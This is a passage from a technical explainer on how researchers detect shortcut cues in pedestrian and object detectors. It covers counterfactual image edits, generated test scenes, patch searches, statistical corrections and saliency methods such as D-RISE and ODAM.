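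IIHS dresses both its adult and child dummies in black shirts and blue trousers for its standard tests. Kidd and Spivey warn that fixed requirements for dummies may encourage manufacturers to build systems that work only for a narrow range of appearances. The dummies' usual clothes would then be a spurious feature of the safety test, as a pavement can be in a benchmark.

The strips in this test were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow clothing. AAA, a US motoring organisation, tested four newer cars with a dummy wearing a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) gives how many times out of five each car avoided the dummy at night.

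| Car | Standard clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 5 |

High-visibility clothing did not generally make the cars perform worse, but the Accord braked in three of its five runs with standard clothing and in none of its five with high-visibility clothing. If clothing had no effect, three braking runs out of ten would all fall in the standard-clothing group one time in twelve, so this result is weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing alongside the IIHS test, in which another Honda never slowed for a dummy with reflective clothing. In daylight, AAA found no harm from high-visibility clothing in any of the four cars.

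### Edits that would reveal a shortcut

When a detector misses more people in one group than in another, the gap could come from anything that differs between the groups, including size, posture, lighting and surroundings. Researchers can narrow down the cause with counterfactual edits, which let them compare the detector's results on each person and on an altered copy of the same person. To test for reliance on light skin, they could darken only the skin in a photograph, by hand or with an image generator, and check whether the detector misses people it had found in the original.

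A test that darkens a pedestrian's skin in an image needs a control, because any change to the image might disturb the detector. Researchers could darken an equally large patch of clothing by the same amount. If this causes just as many misses, the detector is reacting to brightness or contrast in general, not to skin. At night, a person with too little contrast may be invisible to the camera, which is a limit of the sensor and not a shortcut.

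Comparing each person with an edited copy also gives a more precise estimate from a small sample. Suppose researchers darken the skin of 789 light-skinned people, and the detector then misses 30 it had found and finds 10 it had missed. The miss rate rises by 20 / 789 = 2.5 points, with a 95% margin of about 1.6 points. A comparison between the groups in the BDD100K labels has a margin of 3.6 points, so it could not distinguish a 2.5-point effect from chance.

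Two image edits could help explain why a detector misses children more often than adults. The first would shrink an adult to a child's height, keeping the feet at the same point on the ground. The second would replace the shrunken adult with a real child of the same height in pixels. If most of the extra misses come from the first edit, the problem is size; if they come from the second, the detector depends on something about adult bodies or clothes that children lack.

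Researchers could test the effect of reflective strips by digitally adding bright strips to people in existing photographs. These strips cannot cause lens glare, so if the detector then misses those people, the fault lies in the network. Adding dull grey strips of the same shape would show whether brightness matters or whether breaking up the body's outline is enough to cause the misses.

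## Searching for unknown shortcuts with generated images and patches

Edits such as darkening skin or adding reflective strips can only test cues that researchers already suspect. To find other cues, they have to produce many candidates and see which cause errors. The candidates can come from generated images, small pieces of real images, or the labels of a dataset. A search this wide will find some errors by chance, so each finding needs a separate test.

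### Generating cars in many combinations

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023), in *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, looked for combinations of pose, colour and background that make a detector fail on a car. A text-to-image generator could not supply the pictures by itself, because it often got the car's angle wrong and confused the colour of the car with that of the background. SCROD therefore controls each property in a separate step:

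1. Cut a car out of a real side-view photograph.
2. Extract its edges, and have a generator paint a car of the chosen colour along them.
3. Cut out the new car and rotate it, using a network that predicts how an object looks from another angle.
4. Shrink the car and place it in the frame.
5. Fill the background with a plain colour, or have a generator paint a scene from a written description.

The team searched by brute force. On plain backgrounds, they tried 11 colours and generated each rotated car from 16 random seeds, which give different images for the same request. The table shows error rates for three combinations they chose because the detectors disagreed. Brackets show the worst-performing detector's most common wrong answer.

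| Car and background | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | FCOS | YOLOv5x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sports car at −50°, grey | 100% (airplane) | 4% | 50% | 0% |
| Yellow sports car from the side, grey | 0% | 100% (motorcycle) | 31% | 50% |
| Pink smart car at −90°, any colour | 19% | 55% | 100% (train) | 38% |
| Average over all combinations | 27% | 17% | 30% | 7% |

The errors also occurred in painted scenes. FCOS, a one-stage detector, labelled a purple coupé on a foggy street as a suitcase in all 16 images. When the team changed the car's angle from −80° to −70°, FCOS labelled it correctly in all 16.

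Boreiko and colleagues argue that the generator does not cause the failures, because usually only one detector fails badly. That shows the car is still recognisable, but a flaw in the image could make one detector fail without affecting another. This objection applies especially to the painted scenes, because all 16 images of the coupé contain the same generated car and differ only in scenery. A flaw in that car would appear in all 16 images, and could vanish at −70° because the pipeline generates a new view for each angle.

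An error that disappears after a turn of 10 degrees also doesn't look much like the result of a shortcut, because a detector that relied on colour, for example, should fail over a wide range of angles. SCROD finds where a detector fails but doesn't identify which cue is responsible.

The pipeline's successor, described in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024), puts two cars in each scene. The researchers generated nine images for each of 1,200 scenes and scored each scene by the detector's median confidence, so that one bad image could not determine the score. YOLOv5x6 had a higher AP on COCO than Faster R-CNN (54.1 against 46.7), but also a higher error score on these scenes (31.5 against 11.2). Part of the gap in error scores may come from the scoring method, since some detectors give lower confidence scores than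 others even when they are right.

The team also checked whether results on generated images hold for real ones. They slid cut-outs of real cars in front of each other and found that occlusion affected the detectors in much the same way as in the generated scenes, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. The check covered only occlusion, not colour, pose or background.

### An agent that proposes the cues

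SCROD varies a fixed list of properties, so it cannot find a cue that its developers left off the list. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses a language model to propose the cues instead. Its agent, SAIA, guesses what a vision model relies on, then generates and edits images to test the guess. It checks its conclusion on new images, some with the cue and some without, and starts again if the vision model's scores on the two sets do not differ enough.

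The researchers tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with a known dependence, such as a car detector whose score drops outside cities. Its explanations predicted the models' behaviour better than those of earlier methods. SAIA did less well on models with two cues. When a model needed both cues, SAIA found both in four cases out of five, but when either cue was enough, it found both in only one case out of five. This is a serious limitation, because a real detector may use several interchangeable cues.

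SAIA reported that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. If that is right, the detector is worse at detecting people who cross elsewhere. However, SAIA's final check compares two separate sets of generated images, and the people in them may also differ in size, posture or visibility. The check also measures confidence scores, not missed pedestrians. The crosswalk is a good candidate for a stricter test.

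### Patches from a simpler network

A carmaker that buys a model from a supplier may only be able to feed it images and look at the output. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues searched for shortcuts in such a closed model by examining a simpler network trained on the same task. The closed model was a ResNet-50 that classified street scenes by whether they contained a car, so the study demonstrates a method but does not directly show what detectors do.

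The stand-in was a BagNet, the kind of network with which Brendel and Bethge showed how well local patterns work on ImageNet. A BagNet scores each small patch separately and averages the scores, so researchers can see exactly how much evidence for "car" each patch supplied. The search has four steps:

1. Train the BagNet on the closed model's training images, here shrunk to 160 by 100 pixels, with patches of 17 by 17 pixels.
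2. Keep the 1% of patches with the most evidence for "car".
3. Use the dataset's pixel labels to discard every patch that shows part of a car.
4. Take the patches from images without cars, copy each one to 198 positions in its own image, one at a time, and count how often the closed model changes its answer to "car".

The patches that remained after the third step included rubbish bins and a kerb. Many came from buildings or vegetation, and strong edges were common. The table shows the average number of successful positions out of 198.

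| Patch | BagNet | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| High evidence for "car" | 67.4 | 20.6 |
| Random, without a car | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| High evidence, but with shuffled pixels or a single average colour | 12.2 to 16.8 | 5.3 to 8.0 |

The patches selected with the BagNet fooled the closed model at about 10% of positions, compared with 6% for random patches, so the BagNet helped somewhat to find the model's weak points. Destroying a patch's content left 26% to 39% of its effect, and this remainder probably comes from the edges of the pasted square.

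The effect of a patch also depended on its position. Patches worked best in the lower part of the image, particularly in the oncoming lane, and had almost no effect above street level. The closed model seems to have used both a patch's appearance and whether it was somewhere cars usually appear.

A search with 17-pixel patches cannot reveal that a detector relies on a whole pavement. It is also designed to find things that the model mistakes for a car, which would cause false positives. To find causes of missed pedestrians, researchers could instead select patches that count as evidence against a pedestrian and paste them next to real people.

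### Factors that occur together

*Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues, 2022) used labelled data to compare 21 factors, such as distance, fog and contrast, with the recall of six networks on synthetic street images, and of five of those networks on CityPersons. One new factor, boundary edge strength, measures how clearly a person's outline stands out. It is low for someone in a black jacket in front of a dark building.

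The team called a factor performance-limiting if recall changed with it and the change did not simply follow how often each value appeared in the data. Without the second condition, fog might look harmful just because the training images contained little of it. Nine factors qualified: occlusion, distance, height in the image, crowding, fog, wetness, and three measures of edge strength. Occlusion had the largest effect.

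Bayzidi and colleagues recognised that factors such as crowding and occlusion often occur in the same image, and that nobody can tell from one image which of them caused a miss. They therefore looked at correlations over the whole dataset, but these do not separate the factors either. Distant people are nearly always small in the image, so recall will fall with both distance and smallness even if only one of them matters.

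The team chose the factors partly by looking at graphs, so the choice also depended on judgement. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022), a thesis by one of the same researchers, examined the same 21 factors and kept 16. Entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels in a pedestrian's box are, was among the four most harmful factors in the thesis but is not on the paper's list of nine. The thesis used a different measure of performance, which may explain some of the disagreement.

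Matching similar pedestrians does separate factors, at least those in the labels. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, used it to find out why a segmentation network did badly on two of the 3D figures in the CARLA simulator. They paired each pedestrian x who had one figure with the most similar pedestrian y who had another, judging similarity by distance, visibility, size and position in the image. They then averaged the difference in IoU over all sufficiently similar pairs:

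Δ = mean of [IoU(x) − IoU(y)]

Before matching, figure 9 scored 0.16 to 0.18 below each of the four best figures. After matching, it scored between 0.05 below and 0.03 above them, so its low score was mostly due to the difficult circumstances in which it had appeared. Figure 23 scored 0.18 to 0.20 below the best figures before matching and 0.22 to 0.24 below them afterwards, so its appearance was probably the problem. More training images of figure 23 might help, but more of figure 9 probably would not.

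Matching can only account for labelled factors, and background colour was not labelled. Gannamaneni and colleagues also left out the pedestrians the network had missed completely, who matter most for safety.

### Editing real street scenes

Editing an image separates factors more directly, because one factor changes while the rest should stay the same. Diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise, can now alter part of a real photograph from a written instruction. For *SparseWAM* (2026), researchers made 400 pairs of original and edited images for each of four changes: removing the vehicle ahead, adding a pedestrian, turning day into night, and adding rain. Two annotators checked each edit for completeness, unwanted changes and visible flaws, and rejected 1.82% of the edits.

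In *TrafficImag* (2026), a benchmark of roadside traffic scenes, the image editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of attempts to remove a vehicle but only 76.7% of attempts to insert one. An inserted vehicle needs the right lane, direction, size, lighting and contact with the ground, and it can blend in well but break the scene's geometry. Tests that remove objects are therefore easier to trust than tests that add them.

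*SparseWAM* and *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) both study complete driving models, which output a path instead of bounding boxes. The second paper automates the choice of edit. A detector lists the objects in the scene, a vision-language model proposes at most one change from a fixed list, and a diffusion model makes that change in the image. The same pipeline could generate test images for a detector.

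There is less evidence about detectors themselves. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) describes a method that keeps a car and generates new surroundings, steering the generator towards images on which the detector fails. Steering finds failures quickly, but it may also produce patterns that no camera would record. In one comparison by Mütze and colleagues, a detector missed 21% of real obstacles on the road and 38% of painted ones, even though the team had removed failed paintings by hand. The painted objects were of different kinds from the real ones, so they may simply have been harder to detect.

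Redrawing an object with a generator can lower a detector's scores even when the object stays the same. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) reports a test in which a generator redrew objects in nuScenes scenes, based on how each had looked at another moment, and a detector's scores fell modestly. Any test that uses this generator would have to show a larger drop before anyone could attribute it to a shortcut.

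### How a generator causes false findings

Boreiko and colleagues found that an ordinary inpainting model often extended a car beyond its outline and turned it into a larger vehicle, so a detector that then reports a bus may be correct. They trained their own model for SCROD to prevent this, but in their 2024 comparison it preserved the car's pixels poorly and could place cars on trees or in the sea. SCROD's results with inpainted scenes therefore need repeating with a better generator. The results on plain backgrounds avoid this problem but still depend on generated views of the car.

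**The generator has its own associations.** SAIA's image generator almost always drew a man when prompted for "a person wearing a tie". If a generator tends to draw people larger or more clearly on crosswalks than elsewhere, a detector will give the people on crosswalks higher scores even if it doesn't use the crosswalk.

**A repainted region, like a pasted edge, can differ in sharpness from the rest of the photograph.** *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) evaluates blurring as a remedy for such traces in a vehicle detector's training images. In test images, these traces can distract a detector, or make an object stand out and so hide a real weakness.

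### A paired edit test

Researchers could rule out most of these errors with the following steps, illustrated here with SAIA's crosswalk finding. No published study appears to have taken all of these steps with a pedestrian detector.

1. Choose 400 new street photographs, each showing a different person on a crosswalk, and write down the prediction before running the detector.
2. Have a generator repaint the crosswalk as plain asphalt.
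3. As a control, have the same generator redraw the same area of the original photograph with the stripes still in place.
4. Copy the person's original pixels back into both versions, so that the generator cannot have changed them.
5. Check every edit, and discard the photograph if either version fails.
6. Run the detector on both versions and count the photographs in which it misses the person in only one.

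The control matches the real edit in size, location and editing artifacts, but keeps the stripes. A second control could make a visible change to the road that should not affect detection, such as adding a patch of darker asphalt of the same size. If that causes as many misses as removing the stripes, the detector is reacting to any unusual road surface.

Software can do part of the checking. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that the edit changed the intended region enough and changed little outside it. People should then mark every pedestrian they see, without knowing what the edit was for or how the detector responded. If they also overlook a pedestrian the detector missed, the detector's miss is not evidence of a shortcut.

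It also helps to include an edit that should have a large effect, such as hiding the person's legs. If that causes no extra misses, the photographs are too easy for the test to be informative. For driving models, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly compares the effect of removing an object with that of blanking the cameras.

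Suppose all 400 photographs pass the checks, and the detector misses 25 people only when the stripes are gone and 7 only when the generator has redrawn them. The miss rate is then (25 − 7) / 400 = 4.5 percentage points higher without stripes. If the stripes made no difference, each of these 32 photographs would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 25 to 7 would be about 0.21%.

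That is convincing for a single planned test, but less so after a search. Researchers usually accept a result if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. If they test 21 factors that have no effect, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95²¹ = 0.66, or 66%

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. The crosswalk result just passes the 0.24% limit for 21 factors, but it would fail the 0.05% limit for 100 factors.

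Searching every combination of pose, colour and background involves so many tests that this correction could also reject real effects. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the search only to draw up a shortlist, then testing the shortlist on new photographs and with new random seeds. That way, they need to divide the 5% only by the number of shortlisted candidates.

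## Saliency maps for detectors

A saliency map can suggest which features to test, using a single image. It scores each image region by its influence on one output of the model, and usually appears as a coloured overlay. If the map for a pedestrian's bounding box is bright over the crosswalk, the crosswalk is worth testing as a possible shortcut. Researchers first developed saliency methods for image classifiers, and most of those methods don't transfer directly to detectors.

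### One map per box

A classifier gives each class one score for the whole image, so one map can explain that score. A detector may return 20 pedestrian boxes in the same image, each with its own score and position.

Grad-CAM, a method widely used for classifiers, combines the channels of a feature map, each of which holds the values of one feature across the grid. It weights each channel by its average gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if the channel's values rose slightly, and then adds up the weighted channels. Averaging over the grid discards information about location, and Zhao and Chan (2023) point out in *ODAM* that the resulting map highlights every object of the class. If one person is on the pavement and another is on the carriageway, the map does not separate the evidence for their two boxes.

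The position of a box needs explaining as well as its class. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) notes that methods adapted from classifiers mainly explain the class. For example, the road at a person's feet might matter little for recognising the person but a lot for placing the lower edge of the box.

### How D-RISE works

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which explains a box's class and position together. It extends a method for classifiers from Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*. Both hide random parts of the image and record how the output changes, so they also work on a supplier's closed model. D-RISE has five steps:

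1. Choose a target, which consists of a box and a class.
2. Make about 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 by 16 cells, and each cell has a 50% chance of staying visible. Enlarge the grid with soft transitions between cells, and shift it by a random amount.
3. Apply each mask to the image and run the detector on the result.
4. Compare every candidate box from the masked image with the target, and give the mask the score of the best match.
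5. Multiply each mask by its score and add up the results. Pixels that were visible when the detector still found the target get high values.

The match between the target t and a candidate j is:

s(t, j) = IoU of the two boxes × similarity of their class probabilities × objectness of j

Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions. Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. Petsiuk and colleagues omit this term for detectors that don't output it, such as Faster R-CNN.

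Suppose one mask hides only sky, and the best candidate has an overlap of 0.95, a class similarity of 1 and an objectness of 0.9. The mask's score is the product of the three values, 0.86. Another mask hides the pedestrian's legs and the road around them, and the values drop to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. Its score is 0.36, so the pixels it left visible gain less. Because the values are multiplied, a box in the right place with the wrong class scores low, and so does a pedestrian box around someone else.

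With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN. It uses the same masked images for every box in the picture.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested whether D-RISE maps can expose a shortcut by training YOLOv3 on COCO images with a coloured dot at an upper corner of every box around a fire hydrant or a stop sign. On ordinary images, this detector's AP was 11% lower for hydrants and 13% lower for stop signs than that of a detector trained without dots. A dot on empty background could make it falsely detect a hydrant, and the map for that detection highlighted the dot. This is good evidence that D-RISE can reveal a small, separate cue, but the case was easy because the researchers knew what to look for and the dot did not overlap much with the object.

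### Maps from inside the network

Gradient-based methods are much faster but need access to the network. Zhao and Chan's ODAM keeps a separate weight for each cell of each channel:

H = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ ∘ Aₖ), with wₖ = Φ(∂Y / ∂Aₖ)

Aₖ is channel k of the feature map, and Y is the output being explained, such as the class score or one edge of the box. Φ smooths the gradients slightly, ∘ multiplies cell by cell, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Because the weights vary from cell to cell, the map can concentrate on one person in a group. Computing a map takes about 2 milliseconds, compared with about three minutes per image for D-RISE on the same detector, FCOS.

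Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) split a detector's saliency map into maps for individual network channels in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*. Their method starts with the class score of one box and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to how much each unit contributed. Restricting this backward pass to one channel gives that channel's map. To see what a channel responds to, they collect the images in which it contributed most. They treat each channel as a concept, although a channel may not match a nameable thing such as a head.

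Dreyer and colleagues then calculated each channel's context score, which is the average share of the channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object's box. In the detector YOLOv6, frisbee detections relied on channels that responded to dogs. When the team painted a dog out of one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with dogs and had no significant effect in images without them.

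They also tested the context scores more widely by replacing backgrounds with noise or plain colours and measuring how much each channel's relevance changed. The context scores correlated with these changes at 0.80 for YOLOv5 and 0.71 for YOLOv6. Both quantities come from the same relevance method, so a flaw in that method could affect both. The missed frisbee is more direct evidence of reliance on context, but it comes from a single photograph.

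### The saliency share

Developers with thousands of maps need a number to sort them by. A common choice is the saliency share, the fraction of the map's total that falls on the object:

saliency share = saliency inside the object / saliency in the whole image

*Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus* (Szandała and Maciejewski, 2021) measures the share of saliency that falls on the object, using a classifier with nine classes. Snowboards had a share of 28% because the network was relying on the sky above them, yet its accuracy on snowboards was 82%. Camels had a share of 74% and an accuracy of 23%. A high share therefore does not mean that a network recognises the object well.

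The share of saliency that falls on an object is hard to interpret without the object's area. If a pedestrian fills 1% of the image and receives 30% of the saliency, that share is 30 times what an evenly spread map would give. A bus that fills half the image and receives 60% has twice the pedestrian's share, but only 1.2 times what an evenly spread map would give.

The way a method builds its map matters too. Suppose a detector relies only on the pedestrian, who fills 4% of the image. In D-RISE, about 2,500 of the 5,000 masks leave any given pixel visible. Let the average mask score be 0.4, and let it be 0.6 for masks that leave a given pixel of the pedestrian visible. Each pedestrian pixel then gets 2,500 × 0.6 = 1,500, and each background pixel gets 2,500 × 0.4 = 1,000, although the background has no influence at all. The share is:

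(0.04 × 1,500) / (0.04 × 1,500 + 0.96 × 1,000) = 60 / 1,020 = 5.9%

Subtracting the baseline of 1,000 from every pixel raises the share to 100% without changing the detector, so a share means little unless the researchers also report how they scaled the map.

### Traffic signs with controlled backgrounds

Many developers take a low share of saliency on the object as a sign that a network has learned a spurious background. To test this, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, trained networks on synthetic images in which they controlled whether the background was informative. The networks classified images of single German traffic signs, so the study did not test detection.

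The team rendered six datasets, each with 82 types of sign and 500 training and 600 test images per type. In three of them, each sign appeared in its most likely surroundings. For example, a warning about wild animals stood in nature, and a warning about children stood in a town. In the other three, the surroundings were random. Each group of three had one dataset with the camera always facing the sign, one with medium variation in the viewing angle and one with high variation.

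The signs were rendered with the system from *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024), which gives every sign its own dirt and wear and imitates lens and sensor errors. This makes it less likely that unrealistically clean signs affected the results.

Sielemann and colleagues trained three networks on each dataset and made saliency maps for 16,400 test images, all with likely surroundings and a camera facing the sign. They used Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM. Kernel SHAP divides the image into squares, hides many combinations of them, and estimates how much each square adds to the score on average. Grad-CAM uses gradients. The table shows the average percentage of positive saliency that fell on the sign.

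| Network and camera variation in training | SHAP, random surroundings | SHAP, likely surroundings | Grad-CAM, random surroundings | Grad-CAM, likely surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, none | 65.9 | 63.3 | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, medium | 65.4 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, high | 64.4 | 63.9 | 56.1 | 51.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, none | 63.7 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 68.7 |
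| ConvNeXt-Tiny, medium | 63.6 | 62.5 | 81.6 | 70.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, high | 64.3 | 62.9 | 84.4 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, none | 74.2 | 73.1 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| ResNet-50, medium | 73.6 | 73.0 | 91.5 | 92.0 |
| ResNet-50, high | 73.7 | 74.1 | 92.0 | 91.6 |

Background importance usually rose when the surroundings were informative. The sign's share of importance was lower after training with likely surroundings in eight of nine comparisons with SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM. The SHAP differences were small, at most 2.6 points. Sielemann and colleagues consider the trend significant because the margins of error are narrow, but those margins cover variation between images, and the maps came from only one training run per dataset. Some of the smaller differences could therefore be due to chance in training.

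Camera variation had no clear effect, while the variety of signs had a larger one. When the team trained networks on signs of a single shape (round, triangular or rectangular), the sign's share of the SHAP attribution was 3 to 8 points higher than for networks trained on all 82 types. The team suggests that a network that has to distinguish several shapes uses the border between sign and background, which is a legitimate use of background pixels. The single-shape tasks also had only 25 types of sign, which may account for part of the difference.

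Accuracy hardly changed. On signs in random surroundings, networks trained with likely surroundings scored at most 0.08 percentage points lower than those trained with random ones, or about 40 more errors in 49,200 images. They scored slightly higher on signs in likely surroundings, so relying on the background helped a little only when the correlation held.

These results give little support for using a fixed saliency share to test for shortcuts. Even networks trained with random surroundings, which could not help identify the sign, had 26% to 36% of their SHAP saliency outside the sign. ConvNeXt-Tiny trained with random surroundings had almost the same share on the sign as ConvNeXt-Small trained with likely ones (63.6% and 63.3%), so no threshold could reliably separate them. The trend was visible only when matching networks were compared, and a developer with one finished detector has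 no matching network to compare it with.

Some of the variation may reflect how much of the box around it each sign fills. Rectangular signs had the highest shares, followed by round and then triangular ones. A rectangle fills the whole box, a circle 79% and a triangle half, so an evenly spread map would produce the same order. Sielemann and colleagues did not correct for this. When they repeated the comparison of shapes with smaller squares, the shares fell but the order stayed the same.

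Pixels just outside an object are even more useful to a detector than to a sign classifier, because the detector must also find the object's edges. Even a detector that uses no shortcut should therefore show some background saliency around a pedestrian.

### How faithful the maps are

A map is faithful if it highlights the regions that influence the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods produce much the same map whatever the model has learned. The test replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which should change the map greatly. D-RISE passed this test in Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied such tests to gradient-based maps for three detectors and found that the outcome depended more on the detector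 than on the method. The outcome also varied by class, so a method that passes for cars may fail for pedestrians.

Two other tests measure faithfulness more directly. Deletion removes pixels, starting with the most salient, and the score should fall quickly if the map is faithful. Insertion starts with an empty image and adds the most salient pixels first, so the score should rise quickly. For detectors, researchers can track both the class score and the overlap with the original box, as in *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025).

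*PIEDet* (Xiang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on real, hazy street images of people, cars, buses, bicycles and motorbikes. The table includes four of these methods. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

| Method | Most salient point on an object | Saliency share | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 16% | 9% | 0.039 | 0.327 |
| Score-CAM | 16% | 15% | 0.032 | 0.355 |
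| D-RISE | 37% | 7% | 0.066 | 0.278 |
| ODAM | 18% | 17% | 0.090 | 0.271 |

D-RISE placed its most salient point on an object more often than the other methods did, but it had the lowest share of saliency on the object. This may be partly because its masks give every pixel a baseline value. ODAM's share was more than twice that of D-RISE, so whether a detector meets a minimum share could depend on which method the developer chooses. Sielemann and colleagues also found that methods can disagree. For ConvNeXt-Small with a fixed camera, training with likely surroundings lowered the sign's share according to SHAP but raised it according to Grad-CAM.

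ODAM was the most faithful of the four on both insertion and deletion, but these scores have weaknesses. Xiang and colleagues tested one map per class rather than one per box, which does not suit methods designed for single boxes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which uses breast scans, warns that such scores also depend on the size of the removed pieces and what replaces them. A street image with half its pixels blanked out is unlike the images a detector was trained on, and the detector's output may change for that reason alone.

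Ranking saliency methods by how much saliency falls on the object can mislead when the aim is to find shortcuts. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that if a model relies on context, a faithful map must highlight the context. Choosing the method whose maps focus most on the object may therefore hide this reliance.

### What a bright region leaves open

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influence a detector, but not which properties of those parts matter. If the map highlights a pedestrian's jacket, the detector may be using the jacket's shape, its texture or the unnaturally sharp edge of a rendered figure. Szandała and Maciejewski acknowledge that their method would not reveal that a network recognises taxis by their yellow paint. Even when all the saliency falls within an object's outline, the detector could therefore be relying on any shortcut inside that outline.

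Grad-CAM and ODAM locate saliency on the feature map, not in the original pixels. Meivar and Avidan's experiments with grey backgrounds showed that a feature-map cell over a pedestrian also contains information from the surroundings. The saliency map can therefore be bright only on the person even though the road affected the features there. Xiang and colleagues' detector, PIEDet, has the same weakness. It compares each cell with a learned prototype of each class and displays the match as a map, so the map is part of the decision. But training also pushes these matches to fall inside the annotated boxes, which makes the maps look focused regardless of what information the cells contain. D-RISE and SHAP avoid this problem by hiding parts of the input image.

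A gradient-based map is computed from a detector's output, but a missed pedestrian has no reported box. D-RISE can use the annotated box as its target instead. When YOLOv3 missed a backpack, the D-RISE map still highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues took this to suggest that the detector had picked up useful features and lost the object at a later stage, such as non-maximum suppression. However, D-RISE has little to measure if no candidate box overlaps the target in any masked image. In ContextShift, most of the objects lost in unsuitable scenes had no correctly placed candidate box, so the map may be least informative for misses caused by context.

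Another approach is to search for background that prevents detection. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (2024) did this for objects that Grounding DINO had missed or misclassified, and in some of its examples the surrounding background interfered. If hiding a patch of background lets the model detect a pedestrian it had missed, the patch contributed to the miss. This is more direct evidence than a bright region in a saliency map.

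Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors use the tap to find a sink and the poles to find skis, which is sensible where these objects appear together. Saliency on the road beneath a pedestrian is similarly ambiguous. The point where the pedestrian touches the ground helps the detector place the lower edge of the box, so a saliency map for that edge should include some road. Road saliency in the map for the class score would be more suspicious, and ODAM can produce the two maps separately. Even then, relying on the road is a defect only if it makes the detector miss people in places where the car will drive. Testing this requires changing the road and counting the misses.

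## Checking whether detectors represent and use body parts

Concept embedding analysis checks whether a layer of the network contains enough information to locate a human-named concept such as "leg" or "head". This tests whether a detector represents body parts more directly than a saliency map does, since a map can be bright over a pedestrian's legs whether or not the detector has recognised them as legs. A detector that recognises people by their bodies should have this information in some layer, whereas one that relies on upright things on pavements would not need it. But networks also contain information that has no effect on their output, so evidence is also needed that the detector uses what the layer contains about legs.

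### Reading a body part from a layer

The method leaves the trained detector unchanged and attaches a very small classifier to one of its layers:

1. Run the detector on images of people and store the layer's activations. Each position in the feature map holds a list of numbers a, one for each channel.
2. For each image, make a mask that marks the pixels showing the body part.
3. Train a linear classifier with the same weights w and offset b at every position.
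4. Enlarge the classifier's output to the size of the image, mark every pixel where it exceeds 0.5, and compare the result with the mask.

The classifier's output at one position is the probability that the position shows the body part:

p = σ(a · w + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The weights w are the concept embedding, a direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to the body part. Suppose a layer has four channels, the leg classifier has w = (1, −1, 1, 1) and b = −3, and the activations at one position are a = (3, 1, 1, 1). Then a · w = 3 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and p = σ(4 − 3) = 0.73, so the classifier marks this position as a leg. The classifier has to be this simple because a large one could learn to recognise legs by itself, and its success would reveal little about the detector.

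The usual score is the set IoU, which pools the pixels of all test images. If Mᵢ is the true mask in image i and Pᵢ is the predicted one:

set IoU = Σᵢ |Mᵢ ∩ Pᵢ| / Σᵢ |Mᵢ ∪ Pᵢ|

A set IoU can be good even when results on distant people are poor. Suppose the prediction for a nearby leg overlaps the true mask in 600 pixels and their union is 1,400 pixels, while for a distant leg the overlap is 10 pixels and the union is 90. The set IoU is (600 + 10) / (1,400 + 90) = 0.41, although the IoU for the distant leg is only 0.11.

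### Which body parts detectors represent

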